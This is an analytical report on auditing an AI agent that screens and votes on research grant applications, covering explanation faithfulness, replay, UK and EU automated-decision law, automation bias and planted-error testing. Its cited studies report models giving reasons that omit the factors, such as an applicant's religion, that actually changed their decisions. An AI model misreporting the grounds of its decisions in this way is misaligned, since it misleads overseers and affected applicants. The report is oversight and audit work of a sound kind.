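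The 20.7% is a poor comparison with Young's rate because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. Mehta's software also counted words such as "hint" and "notice" as acknowledgements, so some of the false reports may have been statements that there was no hint.

#### Experiments on realistic decisions

Grant applications rarely contain planted answers, so tests on ordinary decisions matter more to the board. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, then checked whether that detail changed the models' decisions without being cited in their reasoning.

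In one test on 2,500 loan applications, the two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair with identical finances, it treated a debt ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. On the grants board, a 3.7-point shift would amount to about 44 of 1,200 applications.

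*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the bank BNY, is the study most relevant to the agent's list of grounds. The researchers gave models 100 invented client profiles with 18 features each. For each client, the models chose one of 13 financial advisers and named the three features that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran each altered profile three times. A feature's necessity score is the share of those three runs in which the model chose a different adviser.

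In 57.6% of responses, at least one feature that the model had not named scored higher than the weakest of the three it had named. This figure overstates the problem, because a model that got its top two features right and its third wrong would still count as a failure. Three runs also allow only four possible scores, so the ranking is coarse, and the eight "models" include one model at four levels of reasoning effort. Even so, the three reasons such a model lists are not reliably the three that mattered most.

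Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, reached a similar result with a different method. They predicted models' choices between two profiles from the models' earlier choices. The predictions were good, but the attribute that best explained a choice only partly matched the one the model named as most important.

#### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations are useful despite these faults. They asked one model to predict another's answer to a slightly different case, first without the other model's explanation of the original answer and then with it. Their measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

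> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 84%, it removes four of every 20 errors, a gain of 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model that made the decision helped more than explanations from other models. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor.

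The agent's reasons are therefore worth keeping as leads. They can direct the officer to page 3 of the form to check whether the project lasts 30 months.

### Checking the reasons

The easiest check is to open the evidence. If page 3 gives a duration of 30 months, the first ground for refusing application 481 stands, whatever happened inside the model. The same check showed the officer that the "missing" report had arrived. It can establish whether the adopted reasons are true, but not whether something else also influenced the agent.

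To test for other influences, the board can change a fact and run the case again. When a recommendation rests on one ground, changing that fact should change the result. Application 481 has three grounds, each of which the agent treats as sufficient, so correcting the duration alone would prove little. The board needs several altered copies of the form and its supporting records:

| Duration | Partner's letter | Earlier report | Expected recommendation |
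|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | Missing | Missing | Reject (the original case) |
| 24 months | Missing | Missing | Reject |
| 30 months | Supplied | On file | Reject |
| 24 months | Supplied | On file | Send to the board |

If the agent consistently rejects the last version, its stated reasons are incomplete. If it sends the third version to the board, the duration was not enough for rejection after all. The board can then take the last version and change something that should not matter, such as the applicant's town.

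The agent can also suggest a test by naming a change that would have altered its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies explanations of this kind, which are faithful only if the model's answer changes when someone makes the edit. As another quick test, the board could ask the agent to compare two applications in both orders, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered "Yes" both to whether X was greater than Y and to whether Y was greater than X.

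Tests on single cases will miss small influences. Across 20 old applications, a shift of 3.7 percentage points would change fewer than one result on average. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 files for each factor they tested. The board could run a whole earlier round through the agent, changing only the applicants' towns, preferably before the new round opens.

### Replaying a case

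To run these tests, the board must replay the case. The audit trail already covers the form, the search results, the instructions and settings, the model version and the output. The board must keep their full text, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash and the awards database will have changed by then. The board must also record the order in which the agent received the documents, any random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random choices), and whether the agent had to give its reasons before or after its recommendation.

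Asking a model for its reasons before its recommendation can change the recommendation. In the housing experiment reported in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), doing so changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied. An auditor who adds "explain your reasoning first" to a replay is therefore testing a different procedure from the one originally used.

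The replay may give a different result even with everything stored. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model picks the most likely word. Even then, small differences in how the supplier's computers group requests and round numbers can change that word and every word after it. Pawar and colleagues ran each altered case three times, even at a temperature of zero. They also found that the factors models named were much more stable when chosen from a fixed list than when described in the models' own words, so the grants agent should cite numbered criteria.

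One replay is weak evidence. Suppose the agent rejects a borderline application 80% of the time, whatever town the applicant lives in. If the board runs it once with each of two towns, the results will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the town will look important when it isn't. Twenty identical results are stronger evidence, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the agent could still give a different answer in up to about 14% of runs.

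#### When the model has retired

The board restored the old model after day 30, and the supplier may have withdrawn MOD-2 by the time an applicant appeals. If the supplier can still run MOD-2 privately, a replay can show how often it rejects application 481 when given the stored inputs. The replay cannot show that the original rejection was justified, or whether the officer read the form. If MOD-2 no longer exists, a replay on its successor shows only how the successor handles the application.

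The same name may also refer to different versions of a model. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that more obvious hints, looser judging and possible updates to the hosted model could explain the difference, but cannot tell how much each contributed.

The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep each version of the model available until the last deadline for a challenge. A board that runs an openly available model on its own machines can keep the model file. If neither option is available, the board should run the tests on a sample of cases during the round and store the results.

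### What the law expects of reasons

In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions depend on how much a human contributed. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, covers significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. People subject to these decisions have the right to receive information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI strongly influenced the outcome.

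The record for application 481 could therefore help settle which rules apply. It shows that the officer checked the grounds and rejected one of them, which is good evidence of meaningful involvement. The board would struggle to prove such involvement from the poor record's "reviewed by staff". When the officer is meaningfully involved, the applicant has fewer rights under Article 22C but keeps her ordinary rights against a public body.

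Article 86 of the EU AI Act can also cover decisions that a human takes on the basis of an AI system's output. Someone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision may ask the institution for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The good record contains both. The right applies only to systems on the Act's high-risk list, which probably excludes research grants, and only where other EU law does not already provide it.

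A public body may have to give reasons for a decision whether or not it used AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. English law has no general duty to do so, but many statutes impose one, and courts often require reasons as a matter of fairness. English courts are reluctant to accept reasons first offered after a challenge, so the board should finish the record before it sends the rejection letter. The *Tameside* duty, which Huq applies to AI recommendations, also requires officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. The entries for evidence and contrary evidence would help show that the officer took these steps.

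Courts expect the reasons to be the decision-maker's own. ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* describes *FJL v TGO*, a South African case about two children's schooling in which an acting judge's ruling contained 11 discrepancies, including a reference to a nonexistent case. On appeal, Justice Ingrid Opperman did not find that the judge had used AI, but she wrote that a judgment must reflect the judge's considered view and that "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent."

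ITWeb also describes an older South African arbitration in which the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld an award first drafted by an assistant, because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The assistant had also worked from the arbitrator's own view of the dispute, and the arbitrator revised the draft heavily. A tribunal that lets an agent draft could record the same facts: what the parties agreed to, what the tribunal member had concluded before the agent began, and what the member changed.

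According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines require AI tools in courts to provide understandable explanations, and they compare this to a judge's duty to give reasons. This is the wrong requirement, because an explanation can be understandable and still omit what changed the answer, as the loan experiment shows. A judge's reasons also commit the judge to a position that an appeal court can overturn. A court that relied on an AI tool's explanation would still have to adopt its own reasons.

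### Can complete records give false assurance?

Vsevolod Shabad, a former head of information security, thinks institutions trust documents too much. In *The three-year test* (2026), an opinion piece, he describes an "audit trail illusion", in which a system can record every input and output without showing who understood the decision or who accepted responsibility for it. He proposes testing whether a senior leader could defend a significant decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without documents or preparation.

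This objection is strong. Shabad argues that as staff move from doing the analysis to reviewing the system's recommendations, newcomers never develop the judgement their seniors had. On the grants board, a new officer might fill in all eight items correctly without knowing why the board limits projects to 24 months. She could apply the limit but not recognise a case that deserved an exception.

But his main example also supports keeping good records. Denmark's financial regulator found that Danske Bank, then in a money-laundering scandal, had documented its decision-making so poorly that its directors could not answer some of the regulator's questions. A ban on documents also makes little sense for high-volume work, since no officer could remember one of 900 rejections three years later. It would be fairer to let her consult the record and then ask her to defend it. The accountable person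 should be able to explain without notes why the board uses the agent and what the criteria are for.

Reviewers can also get false assurance by asking the wrong question. When Arunkumar V asked AI judges whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge spotted the failures when it had to decide whether acting on the explanation would work. A human auditor with a checklist could be misled in the same way if she only confirmed that all eight boxes contain text. She would learn more by taking one reason from each record, opening the page it cites and deciding whether that page supports the result.

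The grants board's auditor also needs the power to act on what she finds. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record explains a decision but does not by itself create consequences, and they suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge. If the auditor finds that page 3 gives a duration of 20 months, she should be able to send application 481 back to the officer, who should have to reply in writing.

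## Testing whether human approval is real

The record for application 481 shows that the programme officer checked the agent's work, but few records are this clear. If she had agreed with the agent on every ground, the record could have looked the same whether she had read for ten minutes or clicked once. The board needs to know which she did. A court may need to know too, because an applicant's rights under data protection law depend on whether a human really took part in the decision.

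### The line between automated and human decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. Refusing a research grant might count if the applicant's salary depends on it. However, Article 22 protects individuals, so a university that applies for a grant in its own name would probably have no claim.

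A human signature alone does not exempt a decision from Article 22. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". If the officer confirms rejections without reading them, those rejections still count as solely automated under the law. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch authority went further in a draft of March 2025, which requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case calls for it.

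Sometimes the automated step counts as the decision even though someone else acts on it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might make the grants agent's recommendation the decision, whoever signs the letter. But SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies, and a court might treat a recommendation within one institution differently.

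When Article 22 does apply, a solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public board can realistically rely only on legislation.

The UK has reversed this default. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

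The safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose the agent rejects one applicant on its own, while an officer reads another's form for five minutes and then follows the agent's recommendation to reject. Only the first applicant can demand human intervention under Article 22C, although the agent may have influenced both decisions equally. An institution that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to involve a human just enough for the involvement to count as meaningful.

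The EU's rule may also change. PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough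 about them.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the summary, and has appealed. No court had issued a final decision when the Board published the summary on 8 October. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's note from November, mentions no ruling.

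The French regulator, which worked with the Dutch one, refers in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number does not help Uber much on whether humans reviewed its decisions, because one reviewer could have handled all 126 cases by reading one every three days. There may have been far more temporary suspensions.

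The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, against a maximum of 4%. It may still be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge.

If the regulators are right about the facts, the Uber decision is an easy case, because nobody reviewed anything. An older ruling against the company is closer to the grants board's situation. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's argument that a human had been in the loop. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court looked at the facts and found the human reviews were only a symbolic act. A written policy of human review was therefore not enough.

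Mills & Reeve point out that Uber's process might also have been illegal under the UK's looser rules, because drivers would still have needed information and a way to get a human review.

### The duty to inquire

Huq proposes using an older rule of English public law, the *Tameside* duty, to fill the gap for officials who sign. The duty is named after a case in which a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and drop an approved plan to replace them. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He ordered the council to carry out the approved plan.

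Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was being unreasonable, which depended partly on whether it could run a tolerable selection without the teachers. The minister knew the teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

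An official with an AI recommendation can be in the same position. The programme officer knows that the agent recommends rejecting application 481. If she doesn't know how often the agent is wrong, she may lack the information to decide how far to rely on it. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

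The duty is fairly weak, however. The authority itself decides what to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central its reliability becomes to a rational decision. He can also point to a Court of Appeal ruling that relevant information matters more when the authority has wider discretion, which would help an applicant whose project the board rejected as weak.

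This argument concerns how courts should apply the duty to AI, and an applicant would have to go to court to test it. Unlike Article 22C, it gives her no direct right to human intervention. But it does cover decisions that a human genuinely made, and it gives a public body a good reason to measure its agent's errors before anyone sues. A board that had never tested the agent would struggle to explain why it thought the recommendations were reliable.

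### Human oversight under the AI Act

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that humans can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the institution that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

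A National Law Review article on the Uber case notes that a system can be high-risk even when a human formally makes the final decision. In the EU, the Act's oversight rules can therefore apply even when an official's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, if the system is on the high-risk list. The Act does not generally bind public authorities in the UK, so these rules do not close the gap that Article 22C leaves there. The duties for listed systems start on 2 December 2027, and systems for research grants are probably not on the list.

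Article 14 sets no standard for how well the overseer must perform. A provider could supply a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, and the overseer could still miss most of the agent's errors. Experiments suggest this is a real danger.

### How people review machine advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a diagnostic category that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately suggested a wrong category for 12 of the mammograms. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but even specialists doing familiar work made many more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong.

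Training people to use language models may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small, and most boards would not accept an agent that is wrong half the time.

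The effect may have less to do with machines than its name implies. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The experiments also tested for selective acceptance, or following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over an algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made officials more alert to discrimination.

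The grants board would find selective acceptance harder to notice than blind agreement. An officer who overturns the agent only when it rejects well-known universities would have a respectable number of overrides, but small colleges would get no benefit from her review.

The work it takes to disagree also affects whether approval is real. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it. The grants board would likewise discourage disagreement if confirming a rejection took one click and overturning it took a page of reasons. Requiring a similar record for both results, as in the good record of application 481, reduces the temptation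 to confirm.

Reviewers seem less likely to over-rely on a machine's advice if they form a view before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants and a simulated AI. Some participants decided first and then saw the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations to the advice did. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. An officer with 18 rejections a day may well start entering a quick guess just to reveal the recommendation.

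None of these experiments lasted for months or involved a reviewer with a backlog, so a board can't use them to judge how well its own officer reviews and has to measure that itself.

### Time, overrides and a blind second review

The audit trail records how long the officer had each form open before she confirmed the rejection. At ten minutes a case, the round's 900 rejections would take 150 hours to review. If she confirmed 300 of them within 20 seconds each, she can't have read those forms. Some quick confirmations are fine, since it takes only a moment to see that an application arrived after the deadline, so the board should compare times within each ground for rejection. A long time is only weak evidence that she read the form, because she may have left it open during lunch.

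The override rate is the share of the agent's recommendations that the reviewer overturns. If the officer overturns nine of the agent's 900 rejections and sends those applications to the board, her override rate is 1%. That rate could come from a careful officer reviewing an excellent agent or a careless officer reviewing a poor one. She may have caught all nine errors the agent made, or caught nine of 90 and missed the other 81.

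Changes in the overturn rate can be more useful than its level. A careful reviewer should have overturned more rejections during the ten days of the faulty update. Her usual rate would produce about two in that time, so eight or nine would be a reason to investigate the agent, and the officer might have noticed the fault before anyone else. If she still overturned only two, it would be worth examining the review itself.

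A blind second review tests the first review on real cases. Another officer decides a random sample of the same applications without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Even careful people disagree about weak projects, so the board should also have two people review some of the cases blind to measure how often they disagree. Otherwise it may mistake ordinary disagreement for a failure of review.

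A blind review needs a large sample when errors are rare. If 14 wrong rejections remain among the 891 that the officer confirmed, a random sample of 60 has a nearly 40% chance of containing none of them. The board could spend ten hours on the second review and wrongly conclude that the officer had confirmed no wrong rejections.

### Planting errors

The board can get more information from the same effort by putting known errors in front of the officer. Software testers use this method under the name of error seeding. On the grants board it could work as follows:

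1. The auditor picks 20 applications from earlier rounds that clearly deserved to reach the board, and changes the names and other details that might give them away.
2. She writes a rejection for each in the agent's usual style, with plausible but wrong reasons.
3. Over the 50 days, these files enter the officer's queue among the agent's 900 real rejections, about two a week.
4. The auditor keeps the list of planted files, and the software holds back any letter about them.
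5. At the end of the round, she counts how many the officer overturned, and labels the planted files in the audit trail so that the totals still match.

If the board plants errors in old applications, no real applicant suffers when the officer misses one. The board should tell her beforehand that it will do this, but not when, and use the result to judge the review process rather than to discipline her.

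Suppose she catches eight of the 20, a catch rate of 40%. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the nine she found are about 40% of all the real errors:

> total errors = errors found ÷ catch rate = 9 ÷ 0.40 = 22.5

About 22 of the agent's 900 rejections were therefore wrong, an error rate of only about 2.5%. She missed 13 or 14 of them, so more than half of the wrongly rejected applicants would still be turned down.

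Twenty planted errors give only a rough catch rate. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of 20 runs from 19% to 64%, so the total number of real errors lies between about 14 (9 ÷ 0.64) and 47 (9 ÷ 0.19). This range is slightly too narrow because it ignores the effect of luck on the nine real catches. With 100 planted errors and 40 catches, the range would shrink to between about 18 and 30, but the officer would spend nearly 17 extra hours on made-up files. A small board could instead plant 20 each round and combine the results, as long as neither the officer nor the agent had changed much.

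The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and that every override was correct. The table shows how much the estimate changes if either assumption is wrong.

| Case | Catch rate for real errors | Real errors found | Estimated total | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 40% | 9 | about 22 | 13 or 14 |
| Real errors are half as likely to be caught | 20% | 9 | 45 | 36 |
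| Three of the nine overrides were wrong | 40% | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The assumption about difficulty is more worrying. The auditor can easily plant a wrong date or a missing letter, but it is much harder to write a convincing but mistaken argument that a good project is weak. If the agent's real errors are mostly of the second kind, the test will overstate how many of them the officer catches. The auditor can reduce this problem by modelling the planted errors on real ones from blind reviews and appeals. To test the assumption about overrides, she can ask a second person to check the nine cases, which would take an hour and a half.

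Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because people find common things more easily. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Twenty planted files would raise the share of wrong rejections in the officer's queue from about 2.5% to 4.6%, which may make her slightly more alert than usual. Planting 200 would make the review look much better than it normally is.

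The test is also limited to wrong rejections. The officer never sees the 300 applications that the agent sends on, so the test can't show how many of those should have failed. The board members have to catch those errors, and the auditor would need a separate test for them.

### Whether the reviewer is a safeguard or a scapegoat

Some critics think that human review mainly gives the institution someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues more broadly that people are unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies make things worse, because the promise of a human check lets governments adopt flawed algorithms and shifts responsibility to front-line staff. He argues that before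 adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

The experiments on doctors support the first part of his case. So does *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Across 106 experiments, humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. On that evidence, adding a reviewer to a very accurate agent could lower decision quality.

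But the same review found that humans and AI together did better than either alone where the human was the better decision-maker to begin with. The officer on application 481 had one advantage over the agent, since she could find a report that its search had missed. Buçinca and colleagues showed that the design of a human review changes how much people rely on bad advice. Green's objection is therefore strongest against human review that nobody has designed or measured, which is probably most human review, judging by Deloitte's survey of boards.

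He is right to demand evidence in advance, and a planted-error test can provide it. The grants board could run the test on an old round before the agent handles any live applications. If the officer caught only one or two of the 20 planted errors, the board should stop calling her confirmation a review. It would have to either treat the rejections as automated decisions, with whatever legal authority and safeguards those require, or give her fewer cases and more time and test again.

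A catch rate of 40% is harder to judge. The officer got nine applicants who would otherwise have lost in front of the board, so her review was real and worth having. Blaming her for the 13 or 14 errors she missed would be unfair if the board knew the rate and kept her workload the same. Neither Article 22 nor Article 22C sets a minimum catch rate, and a court would look at her time, information and authority rather than at a percentage. The board can still use the rate to decide where to spend money. If it doubled the rate to 80% with the same agent, four or five wrong rejections would get through instead of 13 or 14.

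## Working out what the agent contributed to a decision

Planting errors shows how many of the agent's wrong rejections the programme officer lets through, but not how much the agent influenced the round's results overall, including the good ones. The ministry that funds the grants board might ask about that influence before it lets the agent keep its vote, and an applicant might ask whether her result would have been different without the agent.

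The agent can affect a result by voting, by choosing which applications the board sees, and by changing members' minds. Its vote is the easiest of these to measure and probably matters least.

### The agent's vote

A voter is pivotal when changing that one vote would change the result. On this board, the agent is pivotal only when the six humans split 3–3.

The Banzhaf measure, a standard way to calculate voting power, assumes that every other member votes yes or no independently, with equal probability. Six people can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 of these contain exactly three yes votes:

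> Banzhaf measure = 20 ÷ 64 ≈ 31%

Each human member also scores 31%, because all seven votes count equally. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several members can be pivotal on the same motion.

The Shapley–Shubik index is calculated as if the members joined the yes side one at a time. A motion needs four votes, so the fourth member to join is pivotal. If every order is equally likely, the agent comes fourth in one order out of seven, so its index is 1/7, or about 14%. Assuming that every number of human yes votes, from zero to six, is equally likely gives the same figure. The Banzhaf figure is higher because it treats the votes as independent coin tosses, which split the humans evenly more often than one time in seven.

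Neither calculation uses information about how this board votes. Suppose the humans split evenly on 12 of the round's 300 motions, and stay split after the further discussion that the mandate requires. The agent is then pivotal on 4% of motions. The Banzhaf assumptions predict about 94 even splits, and the Shapley–Shubik assumptions about 43. A real board may split less often than either predicts because its members read the same papers and usually agree about the very good and very bad projects.

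The calculated figures are still useful before the first vote, when the board is choosing its rules. If a motion needed five votes instead of four, the agent would be pivotal when exactly four humans were in favour, and its Banzhaf measure would fall to 15/64, or 23%. The Shapley–Shubik index would stay at 1/7 and so would not help the board compare these two rules.

Even 4% may overstate how many results the agent's seat changed. Without the agent, all 12 evenly split motions would have failed if four votes were still required. If the agent supported seven of them, its seat changed seven results, or about 2% of the 300 motions.

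### The applications that never reach a vote

The agent recommended rejecting 900 applications before the board saw them. For those applicants, every measure of voting power is zero, although the agent may have influenced their results more than it influenced any of the 300 motions. The screening also affects the board's votes. If the agent tends to mark down projects without a well-known partner, the board will choose among 300 well-connected applicants and can't correct this by voting.

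How much of this to attribute to the agent depends on what would have happened without it. With no screening, the board would have had to read all 900 applications, four times as many as it did. If the officer had screened alone, she would have rejected many of the same applications for missing a deadline or lacking a document. Screening by the officer is the more realistic alternative, so the board should usually use it as the baseline.

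The blind second review described earlier can supply the evidence if the board extends it to applications that the agent sent on. Suppose an officer screens 100 of the 1,200 applications blind, which takes about 17 hours, and disagrees with the normal process on ten of them. She would have sent seven of the rejected applications to the board and rejected three that went through. At that rate, she would disagree on about 120 of the 1,200 applications, although with a sample this small the true number could be between about 60 and 210.

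If two human officers working separately would also have disagreed on six of the 100, most of this difference is ordinary disagreement between screeners. The board's secretary could test whether the board would have funded any of the rejected projects by adding a few, unmarked, to the list that members vote on.

### Changing members' minds

An agent that never casts a pivotal vote may still have persuaded the people who do. The simplest test is to compare members' final votes with provisional votes they cast before seeing the agent's advice. They must also cast the provisional votes before reading any summaries the agent wrote, because those can influence them too.

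This comparison tends to exaggerate the agent's influence because members also listen to each other between the two votes, and a colleague may make the same point as the agent. The board can separate these effects by withholding the advice on randomly chosen motions. The agent advises and votes on all 300 motions, but for 150 of them the software hides its advice and vote until the humans have voted. Because the selection is random, the two groups should differ only in the advice and by chance.

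In this invented example, a motion counts as agreement with the agent if the human votes alone would have produced the result the agent recommended.

| | Advice shown (150 motions) | Advice sealed (150 motions) |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional votes agree with the agent | 102 | 102 |
| Final votes agree with the agent | 126 | 111 |
| Net movement towards the agent | 24 | 9 |

Comparing provisional and final votes suggests that the agent changed 24 results. But members also moved towards the agent's position on nine motions where they could not have read its advice, presumably because the discussion raised the same points. The advice itself therefore accounts for about 15 results, or 10% of the motions where members saw it. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19%, so the board would need several rounds to tell a small effect from a large one.

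The test can also underestimate the agent's influence, because members who see its advice on half the motions may learn what it tends to object to and apply that to the rest. Some applicants may also complain that the board had the agent's advice for other cases but not for theirs. The board can reduce this problem by giving members any facts the agent finds on every motion, such as a missing letter, and sealing only its recommendation. It should also announce the trial before the round opens.

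#### Experiments on individuals and groups

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar comparison. Of the 572 participants, some acted as advisers, and the rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Those with an adviser stated a provisional preference before the conversation. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with real money. This is a reason not to judge an agent's influence by how much members like it. However, people deciding about their own money may be harder to influence than board members judging a stranger's project.

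Groups can behave differently, and the number of agents matters. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired participants at random, and each saw their partner's description and a score for its similarity to their own. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions.

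| Share of agents in the group | Consensus compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

When agents made up a third of the participants, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When they made up 75%, the group agreed again, but people had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape, with more geometry and fewer comparisons to familiar things. When Chen and colleagues told agents to stick to their own wording, consensus fell further, but the agents had more influence on the ideas the group agreed on.

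The grants board has one agent among seven members, close to the 12.5% condition. If it added two more, agents would make up a third of its nine members, the share at which consensus was harmed most. But describing a shape has no right answer and involves no vote, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a board would fund the wrong projects. It is still a reason for the board to test again before adding agents, because the effect of one agent may not predict the effect of three.

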